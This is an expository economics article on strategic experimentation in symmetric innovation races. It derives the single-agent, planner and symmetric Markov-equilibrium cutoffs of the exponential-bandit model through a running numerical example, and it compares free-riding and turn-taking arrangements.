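# Strategic experimentation in symmetric innovation races: Markov equilibria and efficient effort when rivals' failures are informative

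## The race, the belief and the equilibrium concept

Strategic experimentation is the branch of game theory that studies decision makers who can learn about an uncertain option only by trying it, and who also learn from one another's trials. Innovation races are a leading application. Several firms or laboratories work towards a discovery that may be impossible. Each can see whether the others have succeeded, so every month without a success is bad news for all of them, and each eventually has to decide whether to continue, cut back or leave the work to its rivals. The aim is to work out how much effort the participants choose when each acts in its own interest, and to compare it with the effort that would be best for them as a group.

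The standard model comes from Keller, Rady and Cripps's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (*Econometrica*, 2005). They had in mind cases like drug trials, where health authorities in several jurisdictions divide their patients between an established drug and a new one that may be far better or little more than a placebo. If the new drug keeps failing in one place, doctors everywhere lose faith in it, and one clear success leads all of them to adopt it.

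This model combines two older literatures. Economists who studied patent races usually let the date of success follow an exponential distribution, which has no memory, so a firm that has worked for a year without success is no nearer to it than a firm that starts today. As Doraszelski (2003) pointed out in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's accumulated knowledge then does not affect its behaviour during the race. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, and Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, made the past matter by assuming that firms do not know how hard the problem is. Malueg and Tsutsui's firms grow more pessimistic, invest less and may leave the race. The other literature concerns "two-armed bandits", in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how well they pay.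 Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, trace the formal problem to Thompson in 1933 and Robbins in 1952, and its first use in economics to Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, where the gambler is a firm that sets prices without knowing its demand. Bandit models had a single decision maker until Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, gave many agents the same pair of machines and let them watch each other. In their version payoffs arrive as a noisy stream. Keller and colleagues replaced the stream with rare, decisive successes, which made it possible to write the solutions as formulas.

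### The game

In continuous time, N identical agents each divide one unit of effort between a risky project and a safe option. An agent that puts a fraction k of its effort into the project earns (1 − k)s per unit of time from the safe option. The project is either good or bad, and its quality is the same for everyone. A bad project never yields anything. If the project is good, an agent with effort k has a breakthrough with probability kλ dt in a short interval of length dt, independently of what happens to the others. Each breakthrough pays h on average, so full effort on a good project earns g = λh per unit of time. The safe payoff s lies between 0 and g, so every agent would want the project if it were good and the safe option if it were bad.

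At the start, nobody knows whether the project is good or bad. The agents share the same initial belief p, the probability that the project is good, and their beliefs stay equal because each of them sees everyone's effort and results. A bad project cannot produce a breakthrough, so the first breakthrough raises the belief to 1, and all agents put their whole effort into the project from then on. Work on the project before that moment is experimentation, which may yield a payoff and also produces information.

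A small example has two agents, λ = 1, s = 1 and h = 2, hence g = 2, and a starting belief of 1/2. With λ = 1, an agent working full time on a good project waits one unit of time on average for a breakthrough. At the starting belief, full effort on the project has an immediate expected return of gp = 1, the same as the safe option. The example therefore starts at the myopic cutoff, s/g. An agent that cared only about the present would work on the project above this belief and drop it below. Once any time passes without a breakthrough, the project's immediate expected return falls below the safe return, and only the value of learning whether the project is good can justify further work.

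### How failure lowers the belief

Write K for the total effort of all agents, the sum of their individual k's. In a short interval dt, the chance that nobody has a breakthrough is 1 − Kλ dt if the project is good and 1 if it is bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of "good and no breakthrough" by the total probability of "no breakthrough":

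p + dp = p(1 − Kλ dt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλ dt)]

The denominator equals 1 − pKλ dt. Subtracting p from both sides leaves −Kλp(1 − p) dt over that denominator, and for a very short interval the denominator is as good as 1. So long as nobody succeeds,

dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt.

Without a success, the belief falls faster when agents put in more effort and when a good project would succeed sooner. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks towards either end, since agents who are nearly certain learn little from a short period without a success. The fall is just large enough to keep the belief correct on average. The belief rises by 1 − p with probability pKλ dt and otherwise falls by Kλp(1 − p) dt, so its expected change is zero.

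The law is easier to use in terms of odds. Let (1 − p)/p be the odds against the project; a belief of 1/4 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 against. An interval without a breakthrough divides these odds by 1 − Kλ dt, which for small dt is the same as multiplying them by 1 + Kλ dt. Over a longer stretch the small multiplications compound, and the odds against the project grow by the factor

exp(λ × total effort added up over time).

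*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) uses the same rule with separate rounds. λ is the probability that a single trial of a good project succeeds, and each failed trial multiplies the odds that the project is bad by 1/(1 − λ).

In the example the odds start at 1 to 1. If one agent works full time for half a unit of time without a breakthrough, they rise to exp(0.5) = 1.65 to 1, and the belief is 1/2.65, or about 0.38. If both agents work for that half unit, total effort is 1, the odds rise to exp(1) = 2.72 to 1, and the belief is about 0.27. An agent that did nothing during that time would hold the same belief as the two that worked. Only the sum of efforts enters the formula, so a rival's failure counts for as much as one's own. This is because the project has the same quality for all, the agents are equally able, and each sees the others' efforts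 and results.

The odds form also distinguishes the intensity of experimentation, K, which is the effort at one moment, from the amount of experimentation, which is K added up over time. Keller and colleagues show that, without a breakthrough, the amount depends only on the starting belief and the belief at which work stops. Moving the belief from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the odds from 1 to 3, which takes ln 3 = 1.10 units of effort. Two agents at full effort do this in 0.55 units of time, and a lone agent in 1.10. A race can therefore go wrong by stopping at the wrong belief or by reaching the stopping belief at the wrong speed.

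### Discounting, value functions and the HJB equation

Agents discount future payoffs at rate r, so a payoff at time t counts for e^(−rt) of its size. In the example r = 1, and a payoff one unit of time away is worth 37 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting affects the choice between the project and the safe option through the ratio μ = r/λ, which compares impatience with the speed of discovery. An agent with a small μ loses little by waiting for a breakthrough.

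The value function u(p) is the expected discounted future payoff of an agent that holds belief p and chooses its effort optimally. Keller and colleagues multiply all payoffs by r, so a steady income of s forever has value s rather than s/r. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), omits this factor, so its values for the same game are 1/r times as large. The two conventions agree when r = 1.

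To find u, take an agent with effort k and let J be the total effort of the others, so that K = k + J. Look at a short interval dt. During it the agent earns r[(1 − k)s + kgp] dt. With probability Kλp dt somebody has a breakthrough, and the agent's value becomes g, since it will then work for ever on a project that it knows to be good. If there is no breakthrough, the belief slips by Kλp(1 − p) dt, and the value slips with it by Kλp(1 − p)u′(p) dt, where u′ is the slope of the value function. Whatever the agent has at the end of the interval counts for 1 − r dt of its size. Add these parts up, drop the terms in dt squared, cancel the u(p) that appears on both sides and divide by r dt. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation of the game:

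u(p) = max over k of { (1 − k)s + kgp + Kλp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r }.

Inside the square brackets, g − u(p) is the gain from a breakthrough, and (1 − p)u′(p) is the loss of value from growing more pessimistic without one. Write b for the whole term λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r, the benefit of one unit of experimentation, and c = s − gp for its cost, the safe income forgone less the immediate expected return. The equation then becomes

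u(p) = s + Jb + max over k of k(b − c).

The agent should exert full effort if b exceeds c and none if b is less than c, and it is indifferent between all levels of effort if they are equal. The middle term, Jb, is the benefit the agent gets from the others' work without having to work for it.

Suppose that nobody else is working and an agent plans to experiment for one more instant, then take the safe option for good if there is no breakthrough. The agent's value without a breakthrough is the constant s, so b is λp(g − s)/r, which equals p in the example. At the belief 0.38, the benefit is 0.38 and the cost is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, so the instant of work is worthwhile even though it loses money today. At 0.27, the benefit is 0.27 and the cost is 0.46, so the agent should stop.

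In many races a rival's success does more than inform. Let W be the value, from the moment after a breakthrough, of the agent that achieved it, and L the value of an agent whose rival achieved it. The general form of the equation is

u(p) = max over k of { (1 − k)s + kgp + (λp/r)[k(W − u(p)) + J(L − u(p)) − K(1 − p)u′(p)] }.

Setting W = L = g gives the game of Keller and colleagues. In a patent race where the first success shuts the others out, L is lower, and this change alone alters the agents' incentives.

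### Markov perfect equilibrium

The HJB equation describes one agent's best choice, taking the others' efforts as given. In equilibrium, each agent's strategy must be a best response to the others'. A strategy is a complete plan, which in principle could depend on the whole history of play, including who worked when and who promised what. A Markov strategy depends only on the past events that still matter for payoffs. In this game the belief sums up those events, since it determines the chances of a breakthrough and everyone observes it, so a Markov strategy is a rule that assigns an effort level to each belief. One example is a cutoff strategy, with full effort above some threshold and none below it. If the odds have reached 3 to 1 against the project, an agent with a Markov strategy behaves the same whether the failures were its own or a rival's.

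A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. It is subgame perfect if this holds from every point that play could reach, including points the plans would avoid, which rules out empty threats. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines a Markov perfect equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. It is symmetric if all agents use the same rule. To test whether a rule forms a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, we suppose that the other N − 1 agents follow it and check whether it also solves the remaining agent's HJB equation at every belief. Symmetry is an added restriction, because identical agents need not behave identically, and Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria in which they take turns working.

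Economists disagree about how much the Markov property leaves out. Maskin and Tirole defend it as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and as an expression of the idea that "bygones are bygones". It also sharpens predictions by reducing the number of equilibria. They quote Ariel Rubinstein's objection that the property also stops expectations from responding to past conduct, so that a bargainer whose opponent has demanded 60 per cent seventeen times in a row must still expect a demand of 50 per cent next time. Maskin and Tirole reply that the bargainer in this example is really uncertain about the opponent's preferences, and that a different version of the concept lets beliefs respond to conduct in such cases. A more practical limitation is that agents using Markov strategies cannot punish one another for past shirking. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that when agents may condition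 on past conduct, fully efficient equilibria exist in some relatives of the present game, for instance where the news that arrives is a costly breakdown of a bad project. Inefficiency in Markov equilibrium may therefore be partly due to the equilibrium concept and not only to the incentives in the race.

### Two externalities and three verdicts

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent has no reason to take into account. Innovation races contain two. One is the information externality, the effect of one agent's results on what the others know. In the example, at the belief 0.27, one more instant of work cost 0.46 and brought the working agent a benefit of only 0.27, so it stopped. But a second agent watching would also have gained 0.27 without working, so the pair's total benefit would have been 0.54, more than the cost. This externality leads to free-riding,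 which means working less because others' experiments will supply the information. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, the encouragement effect, in which an agent may work more because its own good news would lead others to experiment further, which benefits it.

The payoff externality is the effect of one agent's breakthrough on the others' payoffs, apart from anything they learn from it. There is none in the game of Keller and colleagues, because a breakthrough does not reduce the rewards available to others. In a patent race it is negative. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, measure it with α, the share of the prize that goes to the first firm to succeed. The other firm receives 1 − α. The value of α ranges from 1/2, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A single event can have both payoff and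 informational externalities. In Choi's model, a rival that completes an intermediate stage moves ahead, but its success also shows that the problem may be easier than it looked.

Models differ on how equilibrium effort compares with the efficient benchmark, the effort a planner would choose to maximise the agents' total payoff. With only an information externality, Keller and colleagues find too little experimentation in every Markov perfect equilibrium. Besanko and Wu (2013) add payoff externalities and, according to Das and Klein, find too much experimentation in the symmetric equilibrium when the payoff externality is negative. Das and Klein find that two equally able firms behave exactly as they would in a cartel, however strong the patent. They attribute the difference from Besanko and Wu to the safe option. In Besanko and Wu's race, the safe option is a separate activity with a known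 income, so a firm that takes it stops racing for the time being. In Das and Klein's race, it is an established method of reaching the same innovation, so a firm that gives up on the risky method can still win.

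## What a planner would do

Rivals work too much if they exert more effort than a planner would choose for them, and too little if they exert less. A planner who directs N agents faces almost the same problem as a single agent with no rivals, so it helps to solve the single agent's problem first.

### An agent with no rivals

Without rivals J = 0, and the HJB equation shrinks to

u(p) = s + max over k of k(b − c).

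Here c = s − gp and b = λp[g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)]/r are the cost and benefit of experimenting, as before, and the agent works full time if b exceeds c and otherwise not at all. If it does not work, its value is s. If it works full time, its value is s + b − c, and writing out b and c turns this into a differential equation:

λp(1 − p)u′(p) + (r + λp)u(p) = (r + λ)gp.

Keller and colleagues give the solution

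u(p) = gp + C(1 − p)Ω(p)^μ, where Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p

is the odds against the project. The first term, gp, is what the agent would expect if it worked on the project for ever, whatever happened. The second term is the value of being free to quit. Its size depends on the constant C, which the differential equation leaves open because it depends on where the agent quits.

Two conditions together determine C and the cutoff belief. Value matching requires the value at the cutoff to equal s, because an agent that quits there earns the safe income from then on. If the agent quits at belief q, this gives C = (s − gq)/[(1 − q)Ω(q)^μ]. Smooth pasting requires the value curve to join the flat line at s without a kink, so u′ = 0 at the cutoff.

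The running example shows why a kink in the value curve at the cutoff would be a mistake. If the agent quits at belief q, then C = q(1 − 2q)/(1 − q)². Quitting at 0.4 or at 1/4 gives C = 0.222, while quitting at 1/3 gives the maximum, C = 0.25. A larger C raises the agent's value at every belief where it works, so the best cutoff is 1/3, where the slope of the value curve is zero.

Setting u = s and u′ = 0 in the differential equation leaves (r + λp)s = (r + λ)gp. Solving for p and dividing through by λ gives the single-agent cutoff,

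p₁ = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs].

We still need to check that the agent wants to follow this rule. Above the cutoff, the value u is convex and has its minimum, s, at the cutoff, so u exceeds s. Since u − s = b − c, the benefit of working, b, exceeds the cost, c. Below the cutoff, u is constant at s, so b = λp(g − s)/r. As p falls, b falls and c rises, so the agent stays out.

In the example, p₁ = 1/3, which is below the myopic cutoff of 1/2. An agent that starts at 1/2 has a value of 1.125. Taking the safe option and committing to the project forever are each worth 1, so the extra 0.125 comes entirely from being able to try the project and then drop it.

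The agent gives up after ln 2 = 0.69 units of time without a breakthrough. A good project has a 1 − exp(−0.69) = 1/2 chance of a breakthrough in that time, so the agent abandons half of all good projects. Keller and colleagues point out that an optimal plan includes such errors, because avoiding them would require the agent to spend more than it could expect to gain. The errors become rarer when the safe payoff is lower or the agent is more patient.

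### Directing N agents

Now let a planner choose everybody's effort so as to maximise the agents' average payoff, which also maximises their total. Let u stand for this average. When total effort is K, the average current income is (1 − K/N)s + (K/N)gp, and a breakthrough by any agent raises everyone's value to g. The steps that led to the single agent's equation now lead to

u(p) = s + max over K from 0 to N of K(b − c/N).

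Only the cost term has changed. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) explain in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that the agents share the cost of each experiment, while each receives the full benefit of the resulting information.

Total effort K multiplies a bracket that does not depend on K, so the planner sets K to N when the bracket is positive and to 0 when it is negative. This all-or-none rule holds because the marginal cost of effort is constant and agents' simultaneous efforts do not interfere with each other. The chance that two agents succeed in the same short interval is negligible. The planner therefore gains nothing by having some agents watch while others work. If each agent's marginal cost rose with its effort, the planner would choose intermediate levels at some beliefs.

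With everybody at work, the differential equation is the single agent's with Nλ in place of λ, while g stays the same. The ratio μ therefore becomes μ/N. The same two conditions at the cutoff give

p_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

A planner with N agents stops at the belief where a single agent with a discount rate of r/N would stop, so doubling the number of agents changes the cutoff as much as halving the discount rate. Hörner and colleagues show that the planner's cutoff still depends on N only through r/N when payoffs also contain random noise and when a bad project can occasionally succeed. In their numerical example with five agents, where a bad project succeeds a fifth as often as a good one, an agent with no rivals stops at a belief of about 0.45 and the planner stops at about 0.27.

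In the example, p_N = 1/(N + 2), which is 1/4 for two agents. At that belief, an instant of work costs 1/2 and is worth 1/4 to each agent, so their combined benefit just covers the cost. An agent that weighed the whole cost against only its own benefit would have stopped earlier, at a belief of 1/3. The table also includes a team of eight, and every team in it starts at a belief of 1/2.

| Agents under the planner | Belief at which work stops | Total effort without a success | Time until work stops | Chance of finding a good project | Average value per agent |
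|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.55 | 2/3 | 1.192 |
| 8 | 1/10 | ln 9 = 2.20 | 0.27 | 8/9 | 1.338 |

A larger team does more total work before giving up, but it gives up at an earlier date. Judging persistence by stopping date would therefore reverse the correct ranking of these three.

### Amount and intensity

The total effort in the table depends only on the starting and stopping beliefs, because the odds against the project grow by the factor exp(λ × total effort) while nobody succeeds. Turned round, this rule gives

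amount of experimentation = [ln Ω(stopping belief) − ln Ω(starting belief)]/λ.

The probability that a good project goes undiscovered is exp(−λ × amount), which equals Ω(starting belief)/Ω(stopping belief). For the planner's pair this probability is 1/3, regardless of how the two agents divide the work or how long they take. The amount is also a natural measure when agents act in separate rounds, and Renault and colleagues use the total number of trials to compare equilibrium with the efficient benchmark.

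Intensity matters because it affects when a success arrives, and later successes are discounted more. The example shows the separate effects of stopping too early and working too slowly. Suppose first that both agents work full time but stop at a belief of 1/3, where a single agent would stop. Each agent's value at the start is 1.177, compared with 1.192 under the planner. Now suppose that they continue to 1/4, as the planner would, but each puts only half its effort into the project. They find a good project two times in three, as often as the planner's pair, and collect half of the safe income while they search. But because the search takes twice as long, each agent's value is only 1.167, which is lower than when they work full time and stop too early.

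Efficient intensity is therefore as high as possible until the belief reaches p_N and zero afterwards. In the symmetric equilibrium of Keller and colleagues' game, agents instead reduce their intensity before stopping, and they stop too soon.

### Whose payoff the planner maximises

So far the planner has counted only the agents' own payoffs, but other planners might count more than that, or something else. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, derives the efficient cutoff for any total reward that a breakthrough brings to the agents, which makes the comparison easy. Let G be the agents' total gain from the first breakthrough, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rise in everyone's later income above the safe level. All agents should work while λpG exceeds s and stop when the two are equal, so the cutoff is s/(λG). For two agents in the example, the immediate reward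 is 2, and each agent's income rises from 1 to 2 forever, which is worth another 2 to the pair at a discount rate of 1. Hence G = 4 and the cutoff is 1/4, as before. How the agents divide G does not affect this planner's cutoff, though it matters a great deal to agents who choose for themselves.

Innovations also benefit consumers. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, add to the firms' profits the consumer gains that no firm can capture, and call the firms' share of the total the appropriability ratio. A planner who counts consumers replaces G with this larger total, which lowers the cutoff in proportion. If firms capture four fifths of the gain, the social cutoff is four fifths of the cutoff that maximises the firms' joint payoff.

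Whether rivals experiment too much or too little can depend on whether the planner counts consumers' gains. Suppose, in the example, that consumers gain 1 per unit of time from the first breakthrough onwards and the agents receive none of it, so the agents' incentives do not change. The consumers' gain is worth 1 today, which raises the total from 4 to 5 and lowers the cutoff from 1/4 to 1/5. Now suppose two rivals both work full time until the belief reaches 0.22, for a total effort of 1.27 if nobody succeeds. A planner who maximises their joint payoff would have stopped them at 1.10 and would conclude that they experiment too much. A planner who also includes consumers would have kept them working until 1.39 and would conclude that they experiment too little.

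Besanko and colleagues use the wider benchmark to design research subsidies. In their model, a firm pays for its research directly instead of giving up a safe income. A firm without rivals or subsidies stops when λp times its prize has fallen to the cost of a unit of effort. If the government reimburses a fixed fraction of the firm's spending, equal to the consumers' share of the total gain, the firm stops where society would want it to. The government does not need to know the firm's starting belief, because neither cutoff depends on it. But if the taxes that fund the subsidy impose costs of their own, Besanko and colleagues show that in general no subsidy achieves the best outcome for every starting belief.

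A third kind of planner wants the innovation as early as possible. Das and Klein think this is a reasonable aim for something like a cure for Alzheimer's disease. In their race, the planner who minimises the expected time to a breakthrough and the planner who maximises the firms' joint profit give equally able firms the same instructions. Their instructions differ if one firm is better at using the new method. The planner who maximises joint profit then has the weaker firm abandon that method while it is still that firm's faster route to a breakthrough. The weaker firm's failures would make both firms more pessimistic about the method, and so shorten the time the stronger firm spends on it.

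Expected time works as a criterion in that race because the established method also leads to the innovation, so success always comes eventually. In the running example, the safe option never produces the innovation and the project may be bad, so the expected time to success is infinite whatever the agents do. A planner could still minimise the expected time assuming the project is good. That planner would keep both agents at work at every belief, because a pause could only delay success and the criterion ignores the safe income. By this criterion, even the pair that works until the belief falls to 1/4 stops too soon.

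## The case that rivals do too little: waiting for others to fail

A planner keeps all N agents at full effort until the belief falls to p_N. In the game of Keller and colleagues, self-interested agents never do this in a Markov perfect equilibrium. One agent's breakthrough shows all of them that the project is good and harms none of them, so each would rather leave the last, least promising work to the others.

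### When an agent prefers to rest

In the agent's HJB equation, u = s + Jb + max over k of k(b − c), the others' total effort J appears only in the term Jb. The agent therefore compares the benefit b of its own work with the cost c = s − gp, as it would without rivals. But the agent learns from its rivals' effort, which raises its value u while the project is still in doubt, so it gains less from a breakthrough, g − u, than it would alone.

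It helps to restate the comparison in terms of u alone. An idle agent has the value s + Jb, so each unit of the others' work is worth (u − s)/J to it. A unit of its own work would produce the same information at a cost of c, and the agent should therefore stay idle as long as (u − s)/J is below c. An agent that works full time has the value s + Jb + b − c, which is above s + Jc exactly when b is above c. Either way, the dividing line is

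u = s + J(s − gp).

An agent works full time if its value lies above this line, does nothing if its value lies below it, and is indifferent between all effort levels if its value lies on it. If nobody else works, the line is flat at s. When others work, the line slopes downwards, reaches s at the myopic cutoff, and becomes steeper as J grows. More work by others therefore widens the range of values at which an agent prefers to rest. In the running example with the rival at full effort, the line is u = 2 − 2p.

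Suppose every agent follows the planner's rule. Each agent then has the planner's value, which equals s at p_N and rises smoothly from there. The line for J = N − 1 is well above s at p_N because p_N is below the myopic cutoff. Over some range just above p_N, every agent's value therefore lies below the line, and every agent would gain by pausing. This means the planner's rule is not a best reply to itself, and since no other rule is efficient, no Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient.

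In the example, the planner's value at the belief 1/4 is 1, and the line is at 1.5. The two meet only at a belief of about 0.44, so each agent is tempted to pause during most of the work the planner wants. If an agent could count on its rival to follow the planner's rule, its best choice would be to work until the belief falls to 0.418, then take the safe income while the rival keeps working until 1/4. This raises the agent's value at the start from 1.192 to 1.239 and lowers the rival's to 1.131. The pair's total value falls, and the rival would not accept this for long.

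### The symmetric equilibrium

If identical agents all use the same rule, that rule cannot consist only of full effort and no effort. At a belief a little above p₁, the cutoff of an agent with no rivals, an agent would want to work if the others did nothing, as a lone agent would. If the others all worked full time, its value would be below the line, and it would want to rest. In a symmetric equilibrium, agents with such a belief must therefore work at an intermediate level that leaves each of them indifferent between working and resting. Keller and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium and give a formula for it.

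Indifference means b = c. Writing out both terms gives a differential equation for the value function:

λp(1 − p)u′(p) + λpu(p) = (r + λ)gp − rs.

To solve it we need to know where the value comes down to s and work ceases. Setting u = s in the equation shows that the slope u′ is positive if this happens above p₁, zero if it happens at p₁ and negative if it happens below. A negative slope is impossible, because the value just above that belief would then be less than s, which every agent can secure by taking the safe option. A belief above p₁ is impossible as well. A lone agent does better than s there, and an agent can always ignore its rivals and behave like a lone agent. Only p₁ remains, and the value curve is flat when it arrives. With the boundary conditions W(p₁) = s and W′(p₁) = 0, the solution simplifies to

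W(p) = s + μs[p/p₁ − 1 − (1 − p) ln(Ω(p₁)/Ω(p))],

where Ω(p) is the odds against the project, as before.

The effort follows from the indifference line. If each of the N − 1 others exerts effort k, the agent is indifferent when W(p) = s + (N − 1)k(s − gp), so

k(p) = (W(p) − s) / [(N − 1)(s − gp)].

This effort is zero at p₁ and rises with the belief. It reaches 1 at an upper cutoff below the myopic cutoff s/g, because the cost s − gp in the denominator falls to zero as the belief approaches s/g. Above the upper cutoff, all agents work full time, and their value has the same form as the planner's, with the constant chosen so that it meets W at the upper cutoff.

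In the example p₁ = 1/3 and

W(p) = 3p − (1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)], k(p) = (W(p) − 1)/(1 − 2p).

At the belief 0.4, W is 1.027 and the cost of working is 0.2, so each agent exerts an effort of 0.027/0.2, or about 0.14, whereas the planner would have it exert 1. The slope of W at 0.4 is 0.788, so the benefit b is 0.4 × (2 − 1.027 − 0.6 × 0.788) = 0.2, which equals the cost and confirms that each agent is indifferent. The upper cutoff is about 0.456. The table follows the two agents from their starting belief of 1/2 for as long as neither succeeds.

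| Belief | Each agent's effort in equilibrium | Time at which the equilibrium pair gets there | Time at which the planner's pair gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.456 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 0.36 | 0.02 | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.006 | 4.54 | 0.31 |
| 1/3 | 0 | never | 0.35 |
| 1/4 | 0 | never | 0.55 |

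In equilibrium, the two rivals keep up with the planner's pair for less than 0.1 units of time and then slow down sharply. A lone agent would work full time until 0.69. From about time 0.4 onwards, the two rivals together have done less work than the lone agent would have done by then.

The rivals are still better off than a lone agent because they share the cost. Each has a value of 1.147 at the start, compared with 1.125 for an agent with no rivals and 1.192 under the planner. In equilibrium, each gets about a third of the 0.067 gain that having a rival could bring.

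### Slowing down without stopping

The last rows of the table illustrate a general result. In a 2003 version of their article, Keller and colleagues prove that the belief never reaches p₁ in finite time. The value W is flat at p₁ and curves upwards above it, so near p₁, W − s is proportional to the square of the distance p − p₁. Effort is W − s divided by a cost that is nearly constant there, so it also shrinks with the square of the distance. Halving the distance to the cutoff therefore cuts the speed of learning to a quarter. In the example, the distance x = p − 1/3 obeys dx/dt ≈ −9x² once it is small, so x shrinks only like 1/(9t). After a hundred units of time, the belief is still about 0.001 above the cutoff and the agents are still doing a tiny amount of work. Keller and colleagues suggest that co-authors of research papers may recognise the pattern, in which everyone spends less and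 less time on the project without anyone withdrawing.

Total experimentation is still finite. As the belief approaches 1/3, total effort and the chance of discovering a good project approach those of a lone agent, who gets an answer sooner.

### More rivals, no more work

Each agent's indifference condition is the same however many rivals it has, so the lower cutoff, the belief at which the value curve meets s, does not depend on N. The amount of experimentation is therefore the same for every N. Keller and colleagues call this very strong evidence of free-riding.

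The formula for k(p) also implies that, in the region of partial effort, the combined effort of an agent's rivals, (N − 1)k(p), does not depend on N. Total effort is N/(N − 1) times this quantity, so it falls as agents join. At a belief of 0.4, two agents in the example exert a total effort of 0.27 and eight agents 0.16. The upper cutoff is also higher with eight agents than with two, at 0.490 instead of 0.456, so the larger group starts to reduce effort earlier. Extra agents speed up learning only above that cutoff, where everyone exerts full effort.

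Adding rivals beyond the first raises each agent's value very little. The value at the start is 1.147 with two agents and 1.153 with eight, and further entrants do not bring it above 1.154. Under the planner, each of eight agents has a value of 1.338, and in a very large group each agent's value could come close to 1.5, which is what it would get if it learned the truth about the project at once.

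Free-riding does not require impatience. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) studies agents who do not discount the future and who receive a little free information from outside. The model covers many kinds of news, good and bad, frequent and rare, and its unique symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium still involves free-riding.

The encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris, in which agents spur each other to work more, is also absent from this game, because an agent can make others work more only by having a breakthrough, and after that it learns nothing more from their work.

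### Taking turns

The symmetric equilibrium uses the agents' time inefficiently, partly because of the symmetry. At a belief of 0.4, only one of the two agents needs to work, and each would do so if sure the other would not. Since neither has any reason to be the one who works, both work a little. Keller and colleagues therefore look for equilibria in which the agents have different roles, each either working full time or resting at any given belief.

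It is not an equilibrium for both agents to work at first, then for one (A) to drop out for good while the other (B) carries on until the belief reaches 1/3. During the final stretch A collects the safe income and learns from B's work, so A has the higher value at each belief. If we work backwards from 1/3, A's value reaches the line u = 2 − 2p at a belief of 0.436, while B's would not reach it until about 0.46. Above the line an agent wants to work whatever its rival does, so A works at beliefs just above 0.436. B is still below the line there and prefers to rest while A works. B must therefore rest for a while and then resume work until 1/3, which is not a cutoff strategy.

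In the example's equilibrium with the most unequal roles, both agents work until the belief falls to 0.458. A then works alone until 0.436, and B works alone from there to 1/3. B wants to delay its unrewarding final stretch of working alone, while A benefits from that stretch and is willing to do some work to reach it sooner. At the start, A's value is 1.190 and B's is 1.143. The average, 1.167, is higher than the symmetric equilibrium's 1.147, although B does slightly worse than it would there.

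This argument depends on the agents being very similar. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) show that when two agents have different technologies for exploring the risky option, there is always an equilibrium in which the agent with the inferior technology uses a cutoff strategy. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) find that when the agents' safe payoffs differ instead, both can use cutoff strategies in equilibrium if and only if the difference is large enough. The agent with the better safe option then experiments less, which they suggest is one reason new technologies often come from start-ups and not from market leaders.

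Identical agents can divide the work below the line in many other ways, swapping places as often as they like. If they swap only finitely often, one of them must be the last to work. That agent expects no more work from its rivals, so it faces a lone agent's problem and stops at p₁. All these equilibria therefore have the same amount of experimentation as the symmetric one, but they differ in speed. The more evenly the agents share the costly part of the work, the closer their values are, and the longer both stay above the line and keep working. Keller and colleagues show that even the least efficient of these equilibria has a higher average value than the symmetric equilibrium at every belief between p₁ and the symmetric equilibrium's upper cutoff.

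If the agents swap infinitely often within a finite time, no agent is ever the last to work, and the work can continue below p₁. The agents take turns working alone, in shorter and shorter stints. In the example, if the belief approaches 0.286, each stint is about half as long as the one before. An agent that works at a belief of 0.3 loses more on its stint than the information from it is worth to that agent. But its work lowers the belief to the point where its rival takes over, and it benefits from the rival's stint. If it shirks, the belief stays the same and the rival does not begin.

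Keller and colleagues show that agents can in this way get as close as they like to the planner's stopping belief. They get there slowly, because only one agent works at a time. The table compares these arrangements for two agents who start with a belief of 1/2. For agents who share evenly and those who swap endlessly, it gives the limit that such equilibria approach.

| Arrangement | Total effort without a success | Time until work stops | Average value per agent |
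|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no rival | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.125 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | tends to 0.69 | never | 1.147 |
| Most unequal turn-taking | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.167 |
| Evenly shared turn-taking | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.168 |
| Endless swapping down to 1/4 | 1.10 | 0.99 | at most 1.181 |
| Planner | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.192 |

Taking turns recovers close to half of the loss in the symmetric equilibrium, and how fairly the agents divide the turns matters little. But they must agree on who goes last, and because they are identical, nothing in the race determines who that is. In the most unequal case, avoiding the last turn is worth almost 0.05 to an agent.

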